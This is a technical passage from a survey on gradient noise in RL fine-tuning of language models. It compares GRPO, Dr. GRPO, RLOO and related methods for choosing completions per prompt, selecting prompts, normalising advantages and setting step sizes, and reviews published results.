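where σₓ is the standard deviation of the gradient from a single completion for prompt x. One more completion for that prompt lowers its term by about σₓ²/Kₓ². If this saving were larger for one prompt than for another, moving a completion between them would reduce the total. At the best split, then, σₓ/Kₓ is the same for every prompt, so the best group size is proportional to σₓ. Survey statisticians know this rule as Neyman allocation. With the leave-one-out baseline, Kₓ − 1 takes the place of Kₓ.

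If noise dominates and the typical score has length 100, σₓ is close to 100√(p(1 − p)). This is 50 for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 30 for one with p = 0.1, so the best split of 16 completions between them is 10 and 6. The table leaves out the common factor 1/B².

| Completions (p = 0.5, p = 0.1) | Error from p = 0.5 | Error from p = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 312.5 | 112.5 | 425 |
| 10, 6 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
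| 6, 10 | 416.7 | 90 | 506.7 |

The best split lowers the error by only 6%. Mistaking each prompt for the other would raise it by 19%, so a bad prediction can increase the error about three times as much as a perfect one reduces it.

The best split multiplies the error of equal groups by the ratio of the square of the average σₓ to the average of σₓ². If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this factor would be 0.925, so the error would fall by 7.5%. If half the prompts had p = 0.5 and the model always solved the other half, the error would fall by half. Unequal groups are worthwhile mainly when the batch contains many prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

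These figures assume that score vectors have equal norms. Hard problems often need longer completions, whose scores have a larger variance, which would call for larger groups. But longer completions take more compute to generate. If variance and compute both grow in proportion to length, the two effects cancel for a budget counted in tokens, and the best group size is again proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

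### Predicting success rates with VIP

The rule needs the success rates before any sampling. VIP, the method in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation*, predicts them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A small embedding model turns each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers. When the language model does better than expected on some problems, VIP raises its predictions for problems with similar vectors too. It then finds the group sizes that give the lowest total variance, keeping each size between a minimum and a maximum.

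Each prompt gets at least three completions. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a single completion would always give a gradient estimate of zero. Because that estimate has no variance, minimizing variance alone could favor a single completion even though the estimate is useless.

VIP sets the group sizes before sampling, so each prompt's leave-one-out estimate stays unbiased and the objective does not change. If the baseline is the group mean instead, prompts with larger groups get slightly more weight.

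In the experiments, three models were trained on DAPO-Math-17k for two passes through the data, with an average of 8 or 16 completions per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 AIME for the runs with an average of 8 completions per prompt.

| Model | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with VIP | RLOO | RLOO with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 9.2% | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0% | 23.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
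| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.3% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 9.5% |

Across both budgets and two years of the AIME, VIP raised average accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons and fell in three. One fall was large, from 45% to 34% on the 2025 AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO. VIP added about 1% to the training time.

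Two results cast doubt on whether lower variance explains these gains. When every prompt gets the same number of completions, Dr. GRPO and RLOO are practically the same algorithm, yet the smallest model scored 7.9% with Dr. GRPO and 3.4% with RLOO. Some other difference between the runs must be responsible, and VIP's largest gain is over RLOO, the weaker baseline. RLOO was also weaker when a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use a search tool. VIP raised its score on the Bamboogle question set from 10.4% to 17.6%, but Dr. GRPO reached 20% without VIP.

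The other reason is that doubling the average group size halves the completion error, which is a larger reduction than VIP is likely to achieve. With equal groups, going from 8 to 16 completions per prompt kept the 7-billion-parameter model's score at 19.0% under Dr. GRPO and lowered all three models' scores under RLOO. If halving the error helped so little, a smaller reduction can hardly explain VIP's gains.

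VIP's predictions also rest on few samples. After each update, VIP replaces its prediction for a sampled prompt with the success rate it just observed, kept slightly away from 0 and 1. At p = 0.1, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so VIP would often predict a success rate near 0 for such a prompt. Even so, over 55 updates its predictions were more accurate than those of a moving average or a ridge regression. Using the ridge regression instead lowered the smallest model's RLOO score from 9.7% to 7.0%.

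Panaganti and colleagues use results from recent visits to each prompt rather than from a single group. They sort prompts into bins by how often those visits produced at least one right answer, then choose a group size for each bin while keeping the average size fixed. They also arrive at a square-root rule. On models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this method raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9.2% to 10.6% relative to GRPO. Their other method keeps group sizes equal and gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. It raised the share by 9.0% to 13.1%. Since reweighting alone did about as well, the gains from unequal groups need not come from less noise.

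### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

Skipping unpromising prompts altogether saves more compute than giving them small groups of completions. Goldilocks, a method by Mahrooghi and colleagues, trains a second language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards from its text. From a random pool of candidates, Goldilocks usually picks the prompt with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random. Because the predictor uses only the text, it also works for prompts the main model has never tried.

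Mahrooghi and colleagues tested Goldilocks on OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than 3 million problems, with 16 completions per prompt. They compared it with plain GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), which picks prompts whose predicted success rate is near a target. All methods used eight GPUs, including the GPU that ran the predictor. The last column shows how many fewer updates Goldilocks needed to match GRPO's final accuracy.

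| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

PCL did worse than unselected prompts on four of the five models, even though it should select much the same prompts as Goldilocks, since a success rate of one half gives the highest standard deviation. One possible reason is that PCL will select trivial or impossible problems when its predictor can't distinguish the two. The best prediction of such a problem's success rate is about one half, but the best prediction of its standard deviation is close to zero, so Goldilocks will not select it.

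Predictions also go out of date. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) bounds a predictor's error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of results per batch grows. The second is proportional to the learning rate, and more data doesn't reduce it, because the predictor describes the model before its latest update. The paper's own predictor uses the latest batch of results to forecast success rates after the next update.

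On Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4% with this predictor and 62.5% with random prompts. PCL again fell below random selection, at 61.9%. Selecting prompts by difficulty can therefore do worse than choosing them at random when the predictions are poor.

Leng and colleagues measure difficulty instead of predicting it. They score each prompt by p(1 − p) plus a bonus for varied reasoning, then fill part of each batch in proportion to the scores and the rest at random, so that every prompt can still be chosen. Refreshing the scores requires sampling completions for the whole data set. With 15,000 prompts and eight completions each, that is 120,000 completions, about as many as 117 updates use at 1,024 completions per update. The bonus is also hard to justify for prompts the model never solves, because varied wrong answers all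 receive the same reward.

Unlike dynamic sampling, these selection rules change the objective. Dividing each prompt's gradient by the probability of choosing that prompt would undo the change, but neither method does this. Mahrooghi and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out problems rose for all five models, which suggests that the change is not serious when training on a large set of mathematics problems. The risk is greater on a mixture of tasks, because the rules could select almost no prompts from a domain in which the model is still very weak.

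### Filtering when the rewards are noisy

Reward variance can also mislead, because some of it may come from chance. Wang and colleagues treat each reward as the completion's expected reward plus random noise with variance τ², and prove that

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √K · √Var(r) / τ.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the gradient's norm is at most √Var(r) times the root-mean-square norm of the score. The random part of the reward alone contributes τ² E‖s‖²/K to the mean squared error. Dividing the upper limit on the gradient's norm by the square root of this contribution gives the bound.

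The bound is too loose to show that noise dominates. Var(r) includes the noise, so it is never smaller than τ², and the bound never falls below √K. With eight completions, it allows a ratio of 2.8 even if the rewards are pure noise.

Replacing Var(r) with Var(r) − τ² corrects the bound, because noise in the reward does not affect the true gradient. Suppose the noise in a judge's scores has a standard deviation τ of 0.1, while the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The bound for eight completions then falls from 3.2 to 1.4. If the scores are pure noise, it falls to zero. With a perfectly consistent verifier, τ is zero and the bound is uninformative.

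Wang and colleagues also tested a filter that ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance, keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total, and drops the rest without replacing them. The table shows the peak success rates of a 3-billion-parameter model without and with the filter. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, FrozenLake is a navigation game on slippery ice, and MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions.

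| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3% | 66.8 → 68.9% | 90.8 → 93.6% | 95.7 → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |

Dr. GRPO gained least, as might be expected because it is closest to the plain estimate. In the plain estimate, a prompt's gradient and the variance of its noise are both proportional to p(1 − p), so equal weights give the best signal-to-noise ratio if all prompts' gradients point the same way and have equal gaps between right and wrong answers. For the two prompts from the earlier example, with eight completions each and a gap of length 5, averaging both gives a ratio of 0.082, while keeping only the prompt with p = 0.5 gives 0.071.

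Wang and colleagues argue that filtering lowers the error because low-variance groups give noisier estimates. That can be true when the estimate is divided by the standard deviation, which amplifies noise in these groups, but without that division their estimates are less noisy than those of other groups.

Their other explanation fits the PPO results better. The training objective includes penalties on drift and on low diversity, and the gradients of these penalties were about equally strong for all prompts. On prompts with little reward variance, the penalties dominate the update. Over time, the model's reasoning shifts towards templates that look varied but hardly depend on the question. The filter removes this pull, which is systematic rather than a result of sampling noise.

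On Sokoban, using more prompts worked about as well as using the filter. With 128 completions per update, training on 8 prompts with 16 completions each scored 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it. Training on 128 prompts with one completion each also scored 23.6%, without the filter.

The filter stopped helping when reward variance mostly reflected luck, as theory suggests it should. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's movements more random, the filter helped at up to 50% randomness but not at 80% or above. The filter also needs reward variance to differ enough between prompts. In two Sokoban setups, the standard deviation of the reward variance across prompts was larger than its mean, and the filter improved results by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setup where the standard deviation was a third of the mean, the filter made results 5 points worse. Wang and colleagues suggest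 checking the ratio of standard deviation to mean on one batch before training.

### Whether rare successes deserve more

Every method so far gives little to prompts with a success rate p near zero. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue for giving these prompts more weight. The plain estimate multiplies the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers by p(1 − p). One of their alternatives multiplies it by 1 − p, which is largest for the hardest prompts. This alternative divides the usual advantage by the group's success rate, so a wrong answer always has an advantage of −1, even when the whole group is wrong.

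They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on Countdown and multiplication, starting from a success rate of 2.5%. The success rate levelled off at about 74% with RLOO and GRPO, and reached about 80% with two of the asymmetric weightings. Three runs of the 1 − p weighting gave similar results. All methods performed equally well for the first 150 to 200 updates. The asymmetric ones then kept improving while many prompts still had very low success rates.

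On GSM8K, where the model started with a 1.3% success rate, the gain over GRPO was slight. Two tasks showed no clear difference, but supervised fine-tuning had already raised the model's success rate on them to 30–40%. The advantage therefore seems limited to models that can barely do the task at the start.

Surprisingly, part of the gain came from groups with no right answers. The average score of a wrong answer is −p(s⁺ − s⁻), so making wrong answers less likely pushes the model towards right ones, but extremely weakly. With p = 0.01, a gap s⁺ − s⁻ of length 5, scores of length 100 and eight completions, the push has length 0.05 and the noise about 35. Yet setting these groups' advantages to zero made training on Countdown less stable and less successful. Perhaps lowering the probability of answers that have just failed helps the model to try others. But on GSM8K, Heckel and colleagues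 had to ignore all-wrong groups for the first 50 or 100 updates, because these groups would have dominated the gradient.

Their theory explains why variance may undervalue hard prompts. In a simplified model without sampling noise, a prompt's success rate p grows at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) times the prompt's weight. GRPO's weighting reaches a target success rate in the fewest updates. If the aim is also to limit the number of completions needed to find a right answer, which grows as 1/p, the best weighting favours hard prompts much more strongly. The mean squared error describes a single update, so it leaves out the benefit of making a prompt solvable, which could let that prompt provide a much stronger gradient for the rest of training.

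The disagreement matters most when choosing group sizes. The variance rule gives a prompt with a success rate of p = 0.01 about a fifth as many completions as one with p = 0.5. Heckel and colleagues suggest giving prompts with such low success rates more completions than others, because at p = 0.01 it takes 69 completions to have an even chance of at least one right answer. They lacked the compute to test this.

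The closest existing test is in the VIP experiments, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model using RLOO with different allocation rules. A rule based on inverse accuracy, which favours hard prompts, reached 6.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 3.4% for equal groups and 9.7% for VIP. But a rule based on inverse variance, the reverse of VIP's principle, also beat equal groups, at 4.9%. Equal groups are such a weak baseline here that the comparison can't establish how many completions a rarely solved prompt should get.

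## Whether dividing by the reward's standard deviation reduces noise

The original GRPO computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of eight completions is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct completion gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct completion gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

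For 0/1 rewards, the effect on the gradient has a simple form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that a group with k right answers out of K gives the estimate

ĝ = σ̂ × (mean score of the right completions − mean score of the wrong ones), with σ̂ = √(k(K − k)) / K.

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by σ̂, the factor would be σ̂². The table gives both factors for groups of eight.

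| Right answers (k) | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Factor without division | Factor with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

Evenly split groups have the largest factor in both columns, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the difference smaller. Before the division, the factor for a group with four right answers is 2.3 times the factor for a group with one. After the division, it is 1.5 times as large.

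### A different objective

As the group grows very large, σ̂ approaches √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it then multiplies a prompt's gradient ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with this rescaling, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The plain estimate maximizes the average of p.

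Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 11% adds 2.4 times as much to the arcsine objective as raising another's from 45% to 55%. Both improvements add the same amount to the plain objective.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other increasing function of p, to p itself. With a single prompt, maximizing any of these functions also maximizes the others. The same is true with many prompts if the model is flexible enough to answer them all correctly. The choice matters when a limited model or a limited number of updates forces a tradeoff between prompts, and Davis and Recht say its effect is then hard to guess.

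Dr. GRPO removes the division because it changes the objective. Bay and Yearick explain that the Dr. GRPO paper calls this effect a question-level difficulty bias because prompts get extra weight just for being very easy or very hard. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

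Whether this extra weighting is harmful depends on what the developer wants. Giving hard prompts more weight can help the model start solving them, as Heckel and colleagues argue, but the same formula gives just as much extra weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered.

### Small groups weaken the reweighting

The arcsine result assumes that the algorithm divides by the true standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) stresses that in practice the algorithm uses estimates of the mean and standard deviation. GRPO computes both from the same completions it scores, so the average multiplier differs from 1/√(p(1 − p)).

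Bay and Yearick find that with eight completions, the expected gradient is 54% of its large-group value at p = 0.05 and 93% at p = 0.5. Reaching 95% takes 69 completions at p = 0.05 and 11 at p = 0.5. They conclude that using the same group size for every prompt gives hard prompts too few completions. But they measure the shortfall against the arcsine objective, so it is a problem only if that is the objective one wants.

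Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for any group size. Their derivation implies that, with 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation only multiplies a prompt's expected gradient by a number that depends on p and K, so the expected gradient still points in the right direction. Averaging over prompts with different multipliers biases the update. With graded rewards, even a single prompt's expected gradient can change direction. The next table gives the multipliers for 0/1 rewards relative to a prompt with p = 0.5.

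| Success rate (p) | K = 2 or 3 | K = 8 | K = 64 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

With two or three completions, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it doesn't reweight prompts and has the same effect as raising the learning rate. With eight completions, no prompt gets more than about 1.4 times the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5, because most groups for an extreme prompt are uniform and contribute nothing. Both the difficulty bias and any benefit from reweighting should therefore be much smaller at K = 8 than under the large-group formula.

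### The effect on noise

Multiplying one prompt's gradient estimate by a fixed number doesn't change its signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing by σ̂ could therefore reduce noise for a single prompt only because σ̂ varies from group to group, and that variation slightly lowers the ratio.

In every mixed group, the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong completions estimates the same gap, s⁺ − s⁻, but the precision varies between groups. If the noise is unrelated to correctness and a completion's score has variance V, the variance of the difference is V(1/k + 1/(K − k)). For K = 8, this is 1.14V with one right answer and 0.5V with four. The combined estimate has the least variance when each group's difference is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, or here in proportion to σ̂². The plain estimate uses these weights, whereas GRPO weights by σ̂ and so gives imprecise groups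 too much influence.

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the squared signal-to-noise ratio only slightly. With eight completions, the ratio falls by about 2% at p = 0.25 or p = 0.1, and by less than 1% at p = 0.5. With two or three completions, it doesn't fall at all. Fan and colleagues list group normalization among the reasons why GRPO's gradients are noisier than those of supervised fine-tuning, but an effect this small can't account for much of the difference they measured.

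The plain weights are also best across prompts if all prompts have the same gap and equally noisy scores. For the two prompts in the earlier filtering example, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, dividing by the exact standard deviations lowers the batch's signal-to-noise ratio from 0.082 to 0.080. If the second prompt has p = 0.01 instead, the ratio falls from 0.072 to 0.060. Estimating the standard deviation from the group shrinks the difference in the second case to less than 1%, again because most of the hard prompt's groups are uniform.

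The division could raise the ratio if prompts with extreme success rates had larger gaps relative to their noise. The formula allows this, but only measurements on real models can show whether it happens.

### The argument from curvature

The best theoretical argument for dividing by the reward's standard deviation is about step length rather than noise. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard deviation indicates how long a step each prompt allows.

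A gradient step approximates the objective as a straight line, and this approximation is accurate over a shorter distance where the objective curves more. In the one-parameter model, the success rate p has slope p(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the curvature is never larger than the reward variance, p(1 − p). The curvature is 0.094 at p = 0.25 but only 0.0097 at p = 0.01. The step can therefore be longer for a prompt with low reward variance.

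The curvature has to stay low along the whole step, and p changes on the way. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature is at most a constant times the standard deviation within a certain distance of the starting point, where that distance is also proportional to the standard deviation. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation, rather than by the variance, therefore gives a suitable step.

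They go on to compare upper limits on the sum of squared gradients over training, where a lower limit guarantees faster convergence. GRPO's limit equals that of plain REINFORCE multiplied by

C = (8/3) × the average standard deviation over prompts and updates.

GRPO has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which means the reward's standard deviation, averaged over prompts, is below 0.375. If all prompts had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 17% or above 83%.

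The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, a simplified model with fixed features, and prompts whose gradients are perpendicular, so that learning one prompt doesn't affect another. Exact gradients have no sampling noise, so the theorem can't show that the division reduces it.

Ge and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that interact weakly, in which GRPO's limit gains a factor equal to the largest ratio between two prompts' standard deviations, while REINFORCE's does not. For a batch containing prompts with p = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the factor is about 5, enough to cancel GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE in most cases. This weakens the guarantee's support for their claim that the division helps most when prompts vary in difficulty.

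Measurements on a real model give only moderate support for the link between curvature and variance. Ge and colleagues used the squared gradient of the log-probabilities as a proxy for curvature. They found that it had a correlation of 0.34 with reward variance at the same update, and almost no correlation between different updates.

### Three phases of training

Ge and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 updates with and without dividing by the standard deviation. They split GSM8K into easy and hard problems, using a larger model to judge difficulty, and ran another test on MATH's Level 2 problems. They separated training into three phases according to how much gradients from different prompts interfere with each other.

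| Phase | GSM8K | MATH Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | No clear difference (updates 0–100) | Division takes the lead (0–150) |
| Middle | Division pulls ahead (100–300), reaching 95% against 92% on easy problems and 85% against 78% on hard ones | Lead of 3 to 5 points (150–400) |
| Late | Lead of about 2 points on easy problems and 3 on hard ones (300–500) | Lead narrows considerably (450–500) |

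The results from late in training fit the paper's theory. At the start, 98% of pairs of GSM8K prompts had nearly perpendicular gradients, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. By update 500 this had fallen to 52%, and dividing by the standard deviation no longer led to faster improvement than training without it.

The early phase is harder to explain. On GSM8K, Ge and colleagues attribute the tie to noise, since reward variance is highest when the model solves about half the problems. On MATH, they attribute the early lead to the same combination of high variance and perpendicular gradients. A simpler explanation for the tie is that the division is almost a constant factor. Accuracy rose from 45% to 70% on easy problems and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, and prompts with success rates in these ranges have standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.5, which also puts C above 1. This would explain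 the tie on GSM8K but not the early lead on MATH.

The gains could also come partly from larger updates. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every group's gradient. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, but this factor grows as the model masters more prompts. Ruling out this explanation requires tuning the learning rate separately for each version.

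Other runs don't show a consistent advantage from dividing by the standard deviation. In Heckel and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, GRPO did no better than RLOO, which doesn't divide. Ge and colleagues cite Bereket and Leskovec, who found that removing the division can make a model's probabilities better calibrated but slows optimization.

### Steps that are too long for easy prompts

Suk and Duan also treat the division as a choice of step size, but reach a less favourable conclusion for prompts the model has nearly mastered. In their analysis, the largest step guaranteed to be safe shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as p approaches 1. The actual step shrinks at the same rate without the division, because it is proportional to p(1 − p), but dividing, as GRPO does, makes it proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly. Ignoring constants, GRPO's step is 3 times the safe length at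 p = 0.9 and about 10 times at p = 0.99.

Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training sometimes stalls below a 100% success rate. Their proof shows that shorter steps are safe, but not that longer steps fail when p is near 1. The runs by Ge and colleagues give no evidence of a serious problem either. On easy GSM8K problems, both versions ended between 96% and 98%, and the one that divides by the standard deviation was slightly higher.

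### Noisy rewards

The division is riskier when rewards differ by chance. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of the normalized gradient when part of each reward is random noise with variance τ²:

MSE ≥ τ² E‖s‖² / (K Var(r)).

Without the division, the corresponding limit is τ² E‖s‖²/K. The normalized error floor is therefore inversely proportional to the reward variance, so it is highest for prompts whose completions all have nearly the same true reward.

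Suppose a judge assigns rewards with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Two prompts have eight completions each, and every completion's score vector has length 100. The true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. Without dividing by the reward's standard deviation, the noise floor is 12.5 for both prompts. With the division, it is 48 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

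The division increases the second prompt's signal and noise by the same factor, so its signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. But averaging across prompts makes the update worse, because a prompt the model can learn little from now contributes about 21 times as much of this noise as a useful one. Even if a prompt's rewards are pure noise, the division gives it advantages as large as those of any other prompt. Filtering by reward variance removes such prompts before they affect the update.

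With an exact verifier, τ is zero and the floor disappears, so this objection doesn't apply to standard RLVR. It applies to model-based judges, and a similar problem arises when a checker occasionally accepts a wrong answer to a very hard prompt.

The training results of Wang and colleagues don't match what we would expect from their floor. FrozenLake's random movements add noise to the reward, yet without filtering, GRPO did far better on it than Dr. GRPO. On their other three tasks, the two were within one point of each other. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length, so the large difference on FrozenLake may have nothing to do with dividing by the standard deviation.

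### The stabilizing term

Training software adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger ε weakens the reweighting, and Davis and Recht show that this moves the objective from the arcsine towards the plain success rate.

The constant in the variance bound of Panaganti and colleagues depends on ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and scores no longer than S, they prove that replacing one completion moves the gradient estimate by at most D/K, where

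D = S (3/ε² + 5/ε).

The variance is then at most D²/(2K) by the Efron–Stein inequality. This bound weakens quickly as ε shrinks, because the proof must cover groups whose standard deviation is close to zero.

The bound is far too loose to show that the division causes serious noise. For ε = 0.1, D is 350S, and the variance bound for eight completions is about 7,700S². But the absolute advantages in a group average at most 1, so the estimate is never longer than S and its variance can't exceed S². The bound falls below S² only for groups of more than 61,250 completions.

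Dividing by the standard deviation can, however, make the estimate more sensitive to a single answer. When one answer in an all-wrong group of eight becomes right, the estimate can move by up to 0.66S with the division and 0.22S without it. As the group size K grows, this largest jump shrinks roughly as 1/√K with the division and as 1/K without it. A constant D that works for every group size therefore has to depend on ε. Such jumps are rare in large groups unless the success rate is extreme, so the typical noise still falls roughly in proportion to 1/K.

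### A comparison that could settle the dispute

A direct test would train three versions of the algorithm on 0/1 rewards from an exact verifier. The first would only subtract the mean, and the second, GRPO, would also divide by the group's standard deviation. The third would instead divide by a standard deviation predicted from earlier visits to the same prompt, which would weight prompts similarly to GRPO without using the current rewards twice. If the third version did as well as GRPO and better than the first, the benefit would come from how the prompts are weighted.

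Each version would need its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds, and all versions would need the same rule for dividing by length. The experiment should cover group sizes K from 2 to 64. At K = 2 the first two versions are mathematically the same apart from the learning rate, so any difference between their results would measure variation from chance or imperfect tuning. If the weights matter, the difference should grow with K.

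Researchers should report accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard prompts, because the two objectives weight them differently and an overall average could hide a trade-off. Repeating the runs with random errors of known size added to the rewards would test the prediction of Wang and colleagues. Before any of these runs, researchers could measure the batch's signal-to-noise ratio at a few fixed checkpoints, using the same completions with and without the division. This would take little compute and would directly test the narrower question of whether the division reduces noise.

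## Whether less gradient noise makes training more reliable

A training run is reliable if it doesn't collapse, if another run with different random seeds produces a similar model, and if the reported gain is larger than chance would give. Gradient noise could affect all three. It most directly affects how large a single step can safely be.

### How noise limits a step

Suppose the gradient of the expected reward J changes by at most L times the distance moved, a property called L-smoothness. A step of size η along the estimate ĝ then satisfies

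J(θ + ηĝ) ≥ J(θ) + η g·ĝ − (L/2) η² ‖ĝ‖².

If ĝ is unbiased, g·ĝ averages ‖g‖² and ‖ĝ‖² averages ‖g‖² + MSE. The expected gain is therefore at least

η‖g‖² − (L/2) η² (‖g‖² + MSE).

This is largest at η = φ/L, where the gain is φ‖g‖²/(2L), with

φ = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + MSE).

An exact gradient has φ = 1, so noise reduces the best step size and the guaranteed progress by the same factor. Progress is no longer guaranteed if the step size is more than twice the best one.

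In the extended one-parameter model at p = 0.25, the squared gradient is 0.035 and the gradient estimate from a group of four completions has an MSE of 6.27, so φ is about 0.6%. Averaging the estimates from 512 such independent groups divides the MSE by 512 and raises φ to 74%.

The large batch makes 133 times as much progress per step but uses 512 times as many completions. If the gradient stayed roughly the same, 512 small steps would guarantee 2.9 times the progress of one exact step, while the single large one guarantees 0.74 times that progress. Noise therefore doesn't waste completions if the steps are short enough, but it requires more sequential updates.

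The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that J curves as strongly in the noisy directions as anywhere else. In the extended example, the added parameters have no effect on correctness, so J is flat in their directions and noise there doesn't lower it. If we count only the noise in the original parameter, φ is two thirds even with four completions. In a real model, parameters that affect only the wording on one prompt may affect correctness on another, so noise in them probably does some harm, but less than the bound assumes.

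### What carries over to Adam

In *Two Clocks* (October 2026), Li, Quan and colleagues approximate Adam's rescaling of the gradient by dividing every parameter's gradient by the same number, √(‖g‖² + MSE). A step then typically has length η, and its component along the true gradient has length √φ η.

With this step, the maximum gain is still φ‖g‖²/(2L), but the best learning rate is proportional to √φ rather than φ. In the example, going from one group to 512 raises the best learning rate 133-fold for plain gradient ascent and 11.5-fold for Adam. When noise dominates, φ is proportional to the number of completions, which explains the rule of scaling Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

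At a fixed learning rate, halving the noise in plain gradient ascent halves the random part of every step. With Adam, it also roughly halves the divisor, which is mostly noise. The random part of the step therefore stays about the same length, while the part along the gradient roughly doubles, which speeds up learning.

Adam actually uses a separate divisor for each parameter, so the effect of noise on a parameter depends on how large the noise is relative to that parameter's own gradient. Li, Quan and colleagues also derive the per-parameter version and find the same dependence on batch size.

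### Learning rates set from the signal-to-noise ratio

Huang and colleagues derive the same factor φ and use it to set the learning rate of each update. They estimate φ by comparing the squared length of the batch's average gradient with the variance of the individual gradients.

This estimate has a large bias when noise dominates. The squared length of the average gradient exceeds ‖g‖² by the MSE on average, so the calculated factor is roughly

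(‖g‖² + MSE) / (‖g‖² + 2 MSE),

which is never below one half. For four completions in the extended example, it gives about 50% instead of 0.6%. The method therefore behaves almost like a constant learning rate when it should be most cautious. Replacing the squared length by the inner product of gradients from two independent half-batches would remove this bias in the signal, though the result would be noisy.

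### From one step to the final policy

Zhou and colleagues link the MSE to the final policy by also assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let the shortfall Δ be the difference between the best achievable expected reward and the current one. Under this condition, ‖g‖² ≥ 2αΔ for some positive α, so the gradient can be small only when the shortfall is small.

Combining this with the one-step bound gives a limit on the expected shortfall after n updates at a constant learning rate:

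(1 − 2αη + Lαη²)ⁿ Δ₀ + ηLV / (4α − 2Lαη).

Here Δ₀ is the initial shortfall and V is the largest MSE the estimate can have. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is a floor caused by noise and is proportional to V. Lowering the learning rate lowers the floor but makes the first term shrink more slowly. If the learning rate instead falls in proportion to 1/n, the floor disappears and the bound shrinks roughly as V/n.

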